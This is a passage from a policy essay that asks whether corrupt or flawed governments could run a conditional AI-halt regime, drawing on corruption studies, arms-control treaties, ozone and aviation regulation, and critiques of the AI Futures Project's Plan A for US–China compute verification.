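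A decision to halt an AI model is more like the driving test. A developer with a safe model has some reason to bribe officials for a faster approval, but a developer with a dangerous model needs to bribe them to get it approved at all. The most dangerous models may also be the most capable and valuable, so their developers would have both the strongest motive to corrupt the decision and the most money to do it with.

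### Which findings carry over to AI

Delhi's system of driving-licence agents probably would not appear in AI regulation. The city issued about 314,000 licences in a year, enough for many agents to make a living, whereas an AI authority might make a handful of important decisions a year. Journalists and rival companies would be watching each one. But if the accusations in the Indian phone case were true, publicity and high office are not enough to prevent corruption, because those decisions involved a minister, large companies and angry competitors who had lost out.

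The finding that officials bend the rules that are hard to check should carry over to AI regulation, because it does not depend on low pay. The amount of compute a developer used is closer to a proof of address, since someone else can check it against records. It is harder to check whether a model could help an amateur make a weapon, which is closer to judging whether an applicant can drive. A corrupt AI regulator would probably have its paperwork in order but get its judgements about danger wrong, and this is a serious problem because a conditional regime depends on those judgements.

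Officials could also block safe AI models, as examiners have failed good drivers. A minister with the power to halt models could threaten to halt a safe one unless its developer did the minister a favour. Because each week of delay is expensive, the developer would have a strong reason to agree. Corruption could therefore cause unnecessary halts as well as let dangerous models through.

Of the three main studies, the one of Chinese companies is the closest match to AI. It involves large firms, former senior officials and influence that may be legal, and China is one of the two countries whose cooperation matters most. But more than 90% of the connected executives came from city governments, while national leaders would probably make the decisions about advanced AI.

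The result may also be weaker in the United States. Olken describes how Raymond Fisman used share prices to estimate the value of connections to President Suharto of Indonesia. Shares in companies close to Suharto dropped whenever he fell ill, and Fisman calculated that his death would have cut the value of the best-connected companies by about 23%. When Fisman and colleagues applied the method to companies connected to US vice-president Dick Cheney, they found no detectable effect, even after his heart attacks. This is only modest reassurance, because the American study covered just 13 companies and measured what investors thought the connections were worth, not whether regulators enforced safety rules.

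Connected companies in China seemed to escape scrutiny when there had been no deaths. If that result is real, it is the most worrying one for AI, because a conditional AI regime has to act on a warning before anyone is hurt. The promotion rules that seemed to work in Chinese provinces would also be difficult to copy, because they relied on counting deaths every year. AI catastrophes would, with luck, be too rare for a yearly count to be useful, so an official could approve dangerous models for years and still have a perfect record.

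The earthquake study adds little here except that the harm from corruption can be delayed. A badly built house can stand for decades, and a dangerous model might likewise cause no visible harm for a long time after a corrupt approval. If the developer had by then published the model for anyone to download, the government could not recall it.

None of these studies can show how much corruption would increase the risk from AI, but even a moderate effect could matter. Suppose honest examiners would wrongly approve 5% of dangerous models, and corruption triples this to 15%. If ten dangerous models are reviewed and the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through rises from 40% to 80%. Eliminating corruption would halve the risk, but only more capable examiners or better tests could reduce the remaining 40%.

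## Have flawed governments run comparable regimes before?

Flawed governments have run regimes with some of the same demands, and a few of those regimes worked for decades. The most useful comparisons are four international agreements and two national safety regulators. None dealt with anything much like AI, but each needed governments to do several of the six tasks, and one or two of those tasks usually caused most of the problems.

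| Case | Hardest task | Governments | Checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet missile treaties | Measuring, later keeping the rules in force | Soviet Union closed and distrusted | Satellites, data exchange, on-site inspection | Thousands of missiles destroyed; last treaty expired in 2026 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Measuring | The same Soviet government | None | Vast secret Soviet programme |
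| Montreal Protocol (CFC-11) | Enforcing | China: strong centre, patchy local enforcement | Air monitoring from abroad | Emissions rose after 2012, fell back by 2019 |
| Iran nuclear deal | Keeping the rules in force | Iran poor, United States much better | International inspectors | Iran complied; the United States left |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Measuring, then deciding | Highly respected US regulator | Largely Boeing's own staff | Two crashes, 346 deaths |
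| Fukushima | Deciding | Japan: honest and competent by most measures | A regulator close to the operator | Three reactors melted down |

### Counting missiles in a closed country

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The limit was easy to set because it was zero, but compliance was harder to measure because the Soviet Union was a secretive one-party state and many American officials assumed it would cheat if it could. Earlier treaties had relied mostly on satellites to verify compliance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the nuclear test ban of the 1960s excluded underground tests partly because the two sides could not agree on how many inspections to allow.

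According to the US Department of Defense, the Soviet government had accepted data exchange and on-site inspection in principle by July 1987. Each side gave the other a list of its missiles and sites. Inspectors spent the first two months checking the lists in person, then watched crews destroy the missiles, and later returned to the sites at short notice. Each country also stationed up to 30 people outside the gates of one missile factory in the other country to check vehicles as they left.

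The On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) counts 749 American inspections in the former Soviet Union by June 1994, and 554 Soviet or Russian inspections of American sites. Both totals include the continuous monitoring at the factories. By May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The inspections continued after the Soviet Union broke up, with three extra entry points for the teams. American inspectors kept their access even though Russia in the 1990s was poor, chaotic and very corrupt.

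New START, which took effect in 2011, limited nuclear weapons rather than banning them, so inspectors had to count them. Each side could deploy 1,550 long-range nuclear warheads and make up to 18 inspections a year. In the most sensitive inspections, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, inspectors picked a missile at short notice, and the hosts could cover its warheads to hide their design but had to leave the number visible. Negotiators even agreed that inspectors could bring "two rolls of adhesive tape", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. The Federation of American Scientists counted 294 inspections by the two sides in about the first eight years, roughly as many as the treaty allowed.

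This kind of sampling catches large-scale cheating much better than small-scale cheating. Ten of the 18 annual inspections could include a warhead count. If Russia had put extra warheads on one missile in ten, ten random counts would have had a 65% chance of finding at least one overloaded missile, and two years of counts would have had an 88% chance. If Russia had overloaded only one missile in a hundred, a year of counts would have had less than a 10% chance. American officials accepted this because they aimed to detect violations big enough to matter militarily, early enough to respond, and a few extra warheads make little difference to a country that already has 1,550.

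Keeping the treaties in force was harder. INF inspections ended in 2001. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* notes that the United States complained of Russian violations from at least 2013 and withdrew in 2019. The end of inspections may not explain the violations, because relations between the two countries had also become much worse.

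New START's inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic. In August 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, Russia barred American inspectors, and the State Department reported that it could no longer certify Russian compliance, according to the Arms Control Association. President Putin suspended Russia's participation the following February. Russia still seems to have stayed close to the limits. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026) cites American intelligence assessments, made without inspectors, that found no large-scale breach, though Russia may have gone slightly over the warhead limit during parts of 2024.

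New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to respect its limits for another year, and President Trump had called this a "good idea", but *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Washington never formally replied. By late September the Kremlin was saying that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that in November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, which is far short of agreeing on numerical limits (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*).

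### A ban that nobody could check

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. Britain's draft would also have banned research and allowed on-site verification. American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions, as the arms-control scholar Milton Leitenberg told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme.

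Five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and factories worked on the Soviet bioweapons programme, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. The institutes and factories operated under civilian cover, including that of Biopreparat, supposedly a pharmaceutical organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and foreign governments had no right to inspect the site.

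Western governments got their first detailed account of the Soviet program in October 1989, 14 years after the convention took effect, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain. Britain and the United States complained to Moscow in May 1990, and Biopreparat helped draft the denial. Ken Alibek of Biopreparat later recalled delivering it to a deputy foreign minister, who told him he knew none of it was true. At least one official responsible for the treaty therefore went along with his government's violation knowingly.

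The lack of inspections also made it harder for the United States to reassure anyone. It had renounced biological weapons in 1969, but in the late 1960s it had run a deception campaign that falsely implied it had a secret programme. Leitenberg and his co-author Raymond Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake" because it may have reinforced a Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped, according to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* from the Federation of American Scientists. Inspectors could have helped correct that belief.

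The convention still has no verification system. The United States rejected a draft in 2001. A working group tried again in December 2025 and failed to adopt a final report, as CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) records. In 2026, delegates were still negotiating what future discussions of verification might cover, according to CBW Events (2026).

### Illegal gas from eastern China

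The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, required all countries to stop making CFC-11 by 2010. Manufacturers had used the gas mainly in insulating foam. Governments report their own production, and by 2010 their reports showed almost none. But in 2018 atmospheric scientists announced that emissions had risen.

NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021), from the American agency that runs one of the two global monitoring networks, gives these estimates in thousands of tonnes a year:

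| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014 to 2017 or 2018 | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) attributed at least 40 to 60% of the global rise in emissions to eastern China, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Monitoring stations on islands in South Korea and Japan had recorded larger bursts of CFC-11 when polluted air passed over them, and the researchers used weather models to work out where the air had come from, without anyone having to enter China. This was partly luck. In Dialogue Earth's *How we traced ‘mystery emissions’ of CFCs back to eastern China*, some of the scientists explain that they could not have found the source if the main emitters had been a few hundred kilometres further west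 or south.

Campaigners found that companies were using the gas to make foam. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Blowing It* (2018) presented evidence from 18 foam companies in ten provinces, whose executives said this was common practice.

Enforcement was the weak point. China's government had signed the treaty, had regulations in place and gained little from the illegal trade. Its own *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system*, circulated by UNEP in 2019, says officials found one illegal plant behind a seafood workshop and others in idle factory buildings. The published evidence does not show whether local officials had missed these plants or tolerated them.

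Inspectors visited 1,172 companies in late 2018 and fined six of them a total of 1.4 million yuan, or roughly $35,000 each. Those fines were not much of a deterrent, but the government also demolished plants, seized chemicals and, in 2019, sent teams to supervise all 16 companies that produced carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material for CFC-11, as a by-product. Cooling Post reported that the first prison sentence involved a company that had bought and used 849.5 tons of CFC-11.

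By 2019, CFC-11 emissions from eastern China were back to their earlier level. NOAA attributes 60% of the global fall to the region, give or take 30 percentage points. Publicity probably helped, but illegal production may have begun to fall before the public announcement in May 2018. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Prinn and Rigby, 2021) found that emissions of two related chemicals began to fall one to two years before those of CFC-11, which suggests that illegal production was declining during 2017 and 2018.

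The recovery was also incomplete. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* reports continuing carbon tetrachloride emissions of 7,600 tonnes a year, though factories can still legally use the chemical to make other products. Nobody has located the sources of the rest of the CFC-11 rise, because much of the world is too far from a monitoring station.

### Iran kept the deal and America left it

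Few governments trusted Iran in 2015. It had concealed an enrichment plant at Natanz until an opposition group exposed it in 2002, and another at Fordow until 2009. Under the nuclear deal, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, compared with about 90% for a weapon, and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of the enriched material. Other countries lifted sanctions in return. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitored Iran's declared sites, and the deal set a 24-day limit for settling disputes over access to undeclared ones.

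The agency repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Iran twice went slightly over its allowance of heavy water, a material used in some reactors, and corrected this both times. President Trump still withdrew the United States from the deal on 8 May 2018. He objected that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles, so better inspections would not have changed his mind. Iran mostly complied for another year, began to exceed the limits in July 2019, and was enriching uranium to 60% by 2021.

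*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay about the AI Futures Project's proposal, says the Iran nuclear deal "barely made it two years" and takes this as a warning about how long a US–China agreement on AI might last. Iran had the worse government by almost any measure of corruption or competence, but it was the United States that ended the deal, and it did so lawfully. Leaving was easier because President Obama had never submitted the deal to the Senate as a treaty. Ratification might not have saved it, though, since Trump also withdrew from the INF Treaty, which the Senate had ratified.

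### Regulators who relied on the company

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was so well regarded that other countries usually accepted its verdict on a new aircraft. It did not have enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it authorised employees paid by Boeing to do much of the checking. Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX that could push the plane's nose down without the pilot's input, based on a single sensor. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, and some of the FAA engineers responsible for assessing it did not know.

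In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the crash killed all 189 people on board. That December, the FAA's own analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency reminded pilots how to respond and let the plane keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after a similar malfunction, killing 157. China grounded the 737 MAX the next day. The FAA waited until 13 March, by which time most other major regulators had acted. China's regulator may not have been better than the FAA, since it had no domestic manufacturer to protect in this case.

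The FAA handled the sixth task, lifting the rules, rather well. It grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, specified what Boeing had to change, and cleared the plane only after checking the changes.

Japan's nuclear regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. According to the Japanese parliament's independent inquiry, which reported in July 2012, the regulator and the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had both known since 2006 that a tsunami could cut off all power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. In 2008 TEPCO calculated that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, then asked for further study and left the defences much as they were. A wave of about that height hit the plant in March 2011.

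The inquiry called the accident the "result of collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO". Regulators and the company both worried that stricter rules would amount to admitting that existing plants were unsafe, which could bring lawsuits and shutdowns. Officials also depended on the industry's expertise, and some could expect jobs there later. The inquiry meant mainly these pressures rather than bribery, and they are close to what Wei and colleagues' interviewees feared for American AI policy.

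Another plant, Onagawa, was closer to the earthquake and had the same regulator. Its owner, a different company, had built it nearly 15 metres above the sea, and it shut down safely. In effect the regulator had let each company decide how much protection to build, and Onagawa's owner had been more careful.

### Why government quality predicts so little

Ranking these governments by honesty and competence beforehand would have been a poor guide to what happened. The Soviet Union is the clearest comparison because it kept one treaty while breaking another. Between 1988 and 1991 it was destroying missiles in front of American inspectors while Biopreparat went on developing biological weapons. Soviet leaders were no more honest about missiles than about biological weapons, but they had let foreigners watch the missile sites, whereas they could hide a laboratory inside a drug factory.

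The Soviet Union also had a stronger interest in complying with the INF Treaty than with the ban on biological weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader from 1985, wanted the INF Treaty, which removed American missiles that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. He had inherited the biological programme from men who had approved it in secret, and it had powerful defenders in the military. Because the two treaties differed in both visibility and Soviet interest, we cannot tell from comparing them how much each mattered. Iran fits the same pattern, since it complied while inspectors were watching and it could still hope for sanctions relief.

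Visibility cannot create an interest in complying. Russia ended New START's inspections simply by announcing it, once it preferred to use them as leverage over Ukraine. A state can stop a check that needs its consent, but China could not shut down two air-monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, and Russia could not shut down American satellites, which is probably one reason Russia stayed near the treaty's limits after 2022.

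Who holds the evidence seems to matter more than how honest the government is in general. The two regulators failed in democracies with low corruption by world standards. In both cases, as with the biological treaty, the people who knew most about the danger worked for an organisation with a strong reason to keep quiet, and no outsider had good access to what they knew. With CFC-11, outsiders had their own measurements.

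The FAA lacked the staff to examine the 737 MAX for itself, so one could fairly object that a government whose regulator depends on the company it regulates isn't really good. But the FAA was competent at most things, so the country's overall reputation or corruption index score would not have warned anyone about this aircraft.

Six cases cannot prove much, particularly since all of them are famous and failures attract more attention than successes. The FAA and its foreign counterparts have certified many aircraft with help from manufacturers' staff, and most of those planes have excellent safety records. Hidden violations create the opposite bias, by making regimes look more successful than they are. Without a defector to reveal Biopreparat, the Biological Weapons Convention might have passed for years as proof that inspections are unnecessary, and some treaties that look successful today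 may also have undiscovered violations. Governments also tend to sign treaties when they already want roughly what the treaty requires, so their compliance may owe little to the treaty. The cases are therefore better evidence of how regimes fail than of how often they fail.

### How AI differs

Speed is the most obvious difference. American and Soviet negotiators began discussing intermediate-range missiles in 1981 and signed a treaty six years later. Scientists needed about five years to notice, confirm and announce the CFC-11 emissions. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first warning about it. If a regime took five years to discover a violation, developers would have long since replaced the model involved.

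Small violations also matter more for AI than they did under earlier treaties. New START could tolerate a few undetected warheads, and the ozone layer could withstand several years of illegal CFC emissions from foam production. NOAA expects the damage to be limited as long as those emissions stay down. If a single hidden AI project could cause a catastrophe, a check that catches only large-scale cheating is not enough. Proposals to count AI chips depend on dangerous projects being large enough to detect, so they will work only as long as training a dangerous model takes many chips.

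Under the INF Treaty, governments owned the missiles and could order their armed forces to destroy them. Private companies develop most advanced AI. Under a US–China agreement, each government would have to convince the other that it was complying, as the INF parties did, while relying on its own companies for much of the evidence, as the FAA did with Boeing. If that evidence was wrong, a government could unknowingly give its treaty partner false information.

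The military value of AI may be the hardest difference to design around. Foam makers had substitutes for CFC-11, and the superpowers could give up intermediate-range missiles because each still had thousands of other nuclear weapons. An AI system capable enough to set off a trigger, especially one for hacking, might be what a defence ministry wants to keep, and its rivals would have no equivalent to use instead. The Soviet leadership similarly valued its biological weapons, and it broke the treaty banning them for as long as it could do so undetected.

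## Can verification and careful design make up for poor government?

Verification and careful design could make up for a lot of dishonesty when the task is to measure what AI developers do, but for much less when leaders have to act on the results. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a recommendation rather than a prediction, and as "the least bad plan we currently know of". Plan A is a detailed attempt to design a regime for governments that do not trust each other, and it aims for an agreement worth signing even if the other side cheats whenever it can.

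### How Plan A would work

Under a plan written by Daniel Kokotajlo's team, the United States and China would begin by declaring where their AI chips are and letting each other's inspectors look. In a July 2026 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo said this first step needs no new technology, because inspectors could visit the data centres and check by hand that the chips are cold, and so switched off. The drawback is that chips earn nothing while they are off. In the plan's scenario, AI development stops for about six months in 2029 while the two countries install monitoring equipment.

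The United States and China would also take joint control of new chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, nearly all in those two countries or in places that depend heavily on one of them. Both governments would tell these companies to sell only to licensed customers, and inspectors from both would check where the chips went.

Existing chips are harder to control because companies have already sold them. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, which makes them difficult to hide. Inspectors would trace the rest through the manufacturers' sales records. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips.

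The chips would then go to licensed data centres that the other country could inspect. Some centres would only run finished models for customers. Others would train new models, and monitoring devices would record what those centres did. The project expects the first devices to cost a few billion dollars in total, and later ones to add 0.1 to 1% to the price of a new data centre. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, also concludes that within a few years governments could verify compliance with rules for AI development in data centres, if they made a serious effort.

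Companies would have to publish nearly all their research, including algorithms and code, but not the trained models. Records of the work would go online as it happened, so rival companies, academics and foreign governments could look for anything dangerous. Kokotajlo pushed for this because he does not trust ordinary auditors. He told 80,000 Hours that a company expecting monthly visits could misbehave between them, and that it might persuade a small team of auditors that a dangerous experiment was harmless safety research.

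Publication would also help anyone running a secret project. The AI Futures Project very roughly guesses that about 67% of progress in algorithms would leak if companies published everything, compared with 47% if auditors released only edited reports and 14% if researchers had to stay on site and could send nothing out. The group still prefers full publication because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects.

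The last part of the plan covers what happens if the agreement collapses. Both countries would have kept building data centres, so a new race could go much faster than the old one. The plan therefore makes the new data centres easy to destroy. Their chips could be designed to stop working unless the rival country kept sending them a code. The United States could also build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its in Canada, where each could seize the other's without attacking its homeland. The owner would presumably wreck the chips before they were seized. The project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction", and Kokotajlo would use both methods.

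### How much could a country hide?

The 98.5% figure looks optimistic next to what outsiders know about China's chips today. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all China's compute.

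That implies a Chinese total of about 2 million, of which 1.5% is 30,000. The range in Epoch AI's estimate is more than 40 times that number. Sales records are also least useful for smuggled chips, because the official buyer is not the real owner.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Plan A, since Epoch AI had no inspectors in China, and smuggled chips in a large data centre still use enough power to attract attention. Chips smuggled by 2025 will also be a smaller share of the total by 2029. But China would have to help find them, and it might prefer to hide some.

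The AI Futures Project tried to work out what a government could do with hidden chips. It imagined a Chinese project under a hydroelectric power station, and estimated how much power the project would need and how fast it would progress. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that such a project would need somewhat more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The AI Futures Project gives the project less than a 10% chance of both staying hidden and moving fast enough to win.

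Kokotajlo adds that anyone who thinks a small hidden project could succeed quickly should worry even more about the large open ones. If 1% of the world's compute were enough to build superintelligence in two years, the companies that hold most of the rest could probably do it in months. This is a good argument that hidden projects are no reason to prefer the present race, but it doesn't show that an agreement would be safe, because if progress needs little compute, both the race and a world with an agreement are dangerous.

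A reader of the project's blog pointed out that a secret project might be worth running for China even if it had little chance of winning. If the agreement slowed the United States down, China would benefit anyway, and the secret project would be a small extra bet. The expected punishment would have to be large enough to deter China, which again depends on whether anyone would impose it.

### Honest audits in dishonest places

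Two field experiments suggest that better rules can make people more honest even before the country as a whole becomes less corrupt. The first was in the Indian state of Gujarat, where private auditors check how much factories pollute. Each factory normally chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution could lose the client.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), tested a different system for two years. The sample was 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, according to 3ie, an organisation that funds studies of development programmes. The researchers randomly put 233 of them in the new system, which made these changes:

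- A random draw decided which auditor each factory had to use.
- Auditors received a flat fee from a central fund, set high enough to cover proper measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Independent technicians went back to a random sample of factories, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
- In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

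Under the old system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit whatever the true level. They reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, when 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a reading that should have failed. The factories they audited then cut their pollution modestly, by about 0.2 standard deviations. Because the first three changes took effect at the same time, Duflo and colleagues could not say how much each contributed.

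Olken ran the second experiment, published in 2007, in 608 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. Government auditors normally checked about 4% of such projects. Before construction began, officials in randomly chosen villages were told that their project would be audited. Engineers later dug samples out of the finished roads and compared the materials with what the villages claimed to have bought. In villages with the normal chance of an audit, about 28% of the spending was missing. Guaranteeing an audit reduced this by about 8 percentage points.

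More than two thirds of the losses continued even though everyone knew the auditors were coming. One likely reason is that the auditors mostly found bad paperwork, which seldom led to punishment. Project officials also gave more jobs to their relatives, which an audit of the accounts would not stop. In some villages, Olken also invited more people to the meetings where officials explained their spending. On average this made little difference, which is a bad sign for the hope in Plan A that public scrutiny will keep companies and regulators honest. But the villagers had no engineers to dig up the road for them, whereas an AI company's rivals would have both the experts and a motive to scrutinize it.

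### Who should choose, pay and check AI auditors?

The Gujarat experiment offers the clearest lessons for treaties like the one Scholefield and colleagues propose, in which accredited private firms could audit AI developers' security and governance. The developer should not choose the auditor. It could pay a levy, but this should go into a common fund that pays every auditor a fee fixed in advance. A second team with the same access should repeat a random sample of the auditors' work.

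Assigning auditors at random would be less effective in AI than in Gujarat because there are so few companies. If five developers shared three qualified auditing firms, every firm would expect to work with every developer soon. An auditor could then go easy on a developer in the hope of getting a consulting contract from it later, so random assignment would have to come with a ban on such contracts.

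The bribes could also be far larger. In the earlier bribery example, even if re-checks made detection almost certain, they would not deter a bribe worth one day's delay unless the government also confiscated the money. Re-checks would help more if the second team could overturn the first team's finding before the developer gained anything from it.

Re-checking works best when there is a right answer. A technician can measure a chimney again two weeks later, and another team could recount chips or compare a training run with its records. But if two teams disagree about whether a model could help an amateur make a weapon, the first may have been corrupt or may have made a reasonable judgement that the second did not share. A bonus for accuracy would be hard to award in such cases, and an auditor might earn it by guessing what the second team would say.

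Somebody also has to run the random draw, hold the money and hire the second team. In Gujarat the researchers helped organise the experiment, and they wanted honest results. A corrupt ministry could fix the draw or appoint friendly re-checkers. A US–China agreement could reduce this risk by letting each country choose who re-checks the other's developers. Those people might exaggerate a rival's violations, but they would have little reason to cover them up.

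### What the parties would still have to trust

*Introducing Plan A* describes the agreement as "trustless", which overstates what verification can do. Friedman replies in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the parties would still have to trust the initial declarations of compute, the monitoring devices, the inspectors and whoever settled disputes. They would also have to trust each other not to use inspections for spying. He notes that, by the AI Futures Project's own assessment, some core work on verification is behind schedule or has not started.

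Engineers have partial answers to some of these problems. Inspectors can compare declarations with factory records and electricity use. Neither country is likely to trust a chip that the other made, so one design uses a piece of glass to split the light in a data centre's fibre-optic cables. The glass contains no electronics to tamper with. Each country gets its own copy of the signal and analyses it on its own computers. The inspecting country stores a short identifying code for each output. It later picks some outputs at random and has the calculations repeated in a sealed room, to check that they produce the same result and comply with the rules.

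Random checks can be powerful. If a share *p* of a data centre's work breaks the rules, the chance that *n* checks all miss it is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 1% of the work is forbidden, 300 checks will all miss it only about 5% of the time. Ten thousand checks can detect a share as small as 0.03% with the same reliability. The number of checks needed to detect a given share does not depend on the size of the data centre. But 1% of the work in a centre with 100,000 chips equals 1,000 chips running all the time, so larger centres need to meet a stricter standard. The calculation assumes that checkers will recognise forbidden work when they see it. The design suits data centres that serve customers. It would be harder to use for training, where thousands of chips work on the same calculation and repeating it could tie up the whole site.

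These methods replace trust in a government with trust in things its rival can test. That is an improvement, and the American inspectors who watched the Soviet Union destroy its missiles relied on something similar. But the methods do not help with disputes, because two countries can disagree about what the same records mean.

Friedman also objects that monitoring gives nobody the legal power to act. American data centres are private property, Congress controls spending, owners could take their complaints to court, and the Senate has to approve treaties. China can direct its companies more easily but is badly suited to independent audits and openness about military work. Friedman thinks Plan A relies on each country having the other's strengths. Outside experts could reduce how much an agency needs to know about AI, but they could not order a company to stop.

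Kokotajlo has moved some way towards this view. He told 80,000 Hours that he now wishes the scenario had begun with the United States regulating its own companies, before it made a deal with China. He would like a law that gives the government clear power over AI development and lets the Supreme Court or a committee of Congress check how the president uses it. His answer to the objection requires better government, which verification was supposed to make less necessary.

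### Evidence that nobody acts on

Even if monitoring works perfectly, countries still have to agree on what to forbid. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay on the plan, objects that the plan barely explains how they would do this, though it covers at length how they would see and destroy each other's compute. In the plan's own example, set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while people use it. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators find it frightening. The two presidents threaten each other over the phone until China agrees to a ban. The agreement has no rule for settling such disputes, so the result depends on which country can put more pressure on the other.

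A member of the project replied that the team had discussed how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. The member added that even without one, countries would be better off than they are now if they could see what was happening. This is probably true, but it also means that the quality of the decisions depends on whoever is in office.

The threat to destroy compute is supposed to make those people act. Luisa Rodriguez, the interviewer at 80,000 Hours, asked whether anyone would carry it out, because a country that destroyed its rival's data centres could expect to lose its own. Kokotajlo agreed that the cost would be huge, and said he wanted it to be, so that countries would not destroy data centres over a trade dispute. But he said the threat could fail if a new American president let companies start building superintelligence and other countries thought it would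 probably be safe but were not sure. They might be "too chicken" to wreck the world economy over a disaster that probably wouldn't happen, and the United States would go ahead. The cost would also grow as economies came to depend more on AI, so the threat could become less believable the longer the agreement lasted.

Nuclear deterrence has clearer signals. Radar can detect missiles in flight, and each side knows the other can detect them. The essayist pointed out in a later exchange that the equivalent for AI would be a panel of experts, known for disagreeing, who concluded that someone might have launched something.

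Kokotajlo worries most that regulators under Plan A will approve something dangerous, which he thinks is most likely in the plan's early years, before they have had time to learn. He defends the plan by arguing that regulators would at least hear from a company's rivals, as a court hears lawyers for both sides, and that they would know less under every other way of building superintelligence. He said people who find the risk too high should prefer to stop development altogether.

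Bad decisions also weaken the case for letting compute grow. *Executive summary*, hardlyworking1's unofficial guide to the scenario, reports that Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project thinks more data centres are a good idea only if faster progress has large benefits and both verification and the threat of destruction are reliable. Tom Davidson, a critic of this part of the plan, would limit new data centres and let algorithms improve instead. If the agreement then broke down, companies would need time to build more compute before they could race at full speed. Kokotajlo called this a reasonable alternative, although governments cannot undo the discovery of an algorithm the way they can switch off a data centre.

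### Which tasks design can take over

The six tasks differ a good deal in how much of the work good design can do.

| Task | What design can do | What still depends on government |
|---|---|---|
| Set the trigger | Some: outsiders who can read the research can challenge a bad threshold | Choosing the threshold |
| Measure | Much: rivals can count chips and check records of their use | Judging how dangerous a model is |
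| Decide to act | Little: the law can make a halt the default | Judging unclear evidence and accepting the cost |
| Enforce | A good deal at known sites: rivals can see whether work has stopped | Legal power over companies, and finding hidden sites |
| Keep the rules in force | Little: a treaty can make leaving expensive | Wanting to stay after each change of leader |
| Lift the rules when it is safe | Some: outsiders can test the evidence for restarting | Agreeing with rivals that the evidence is good enough |

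Verification and careful design help enforcement more than one might expect. A minister who wanted to let a favoured company ignore a halt would have to do so in front of foreign inspectors, and if the company's chips needed a code from abroad to run, the rival government could switch them off. But the rival could also do this for bad reasons, so a government with any doubts about its rival's honesty would hesitate to accept the requirement.

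Designers could also ask less of governments by choosing rules that are easier to apply. Kokotajlo suggests that companies should spend no more than about 20% of their compute on research and training, compared with perhaps half today, and use the rest to serve customers. Inspectors would only have to know what kind of work a data centre was doing. He thinks a government with little expertise could enforce this almost immediately, and guesses that it would slow AI progress by 25 to 50%. This limit would be a relatively easy trigger to check, like the proof of address in Delhi. But it would restrict harmless research as much as dangerous research, and a company could still do something catastrophic with the 20%.

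## Could a badly run regime be worse than none?

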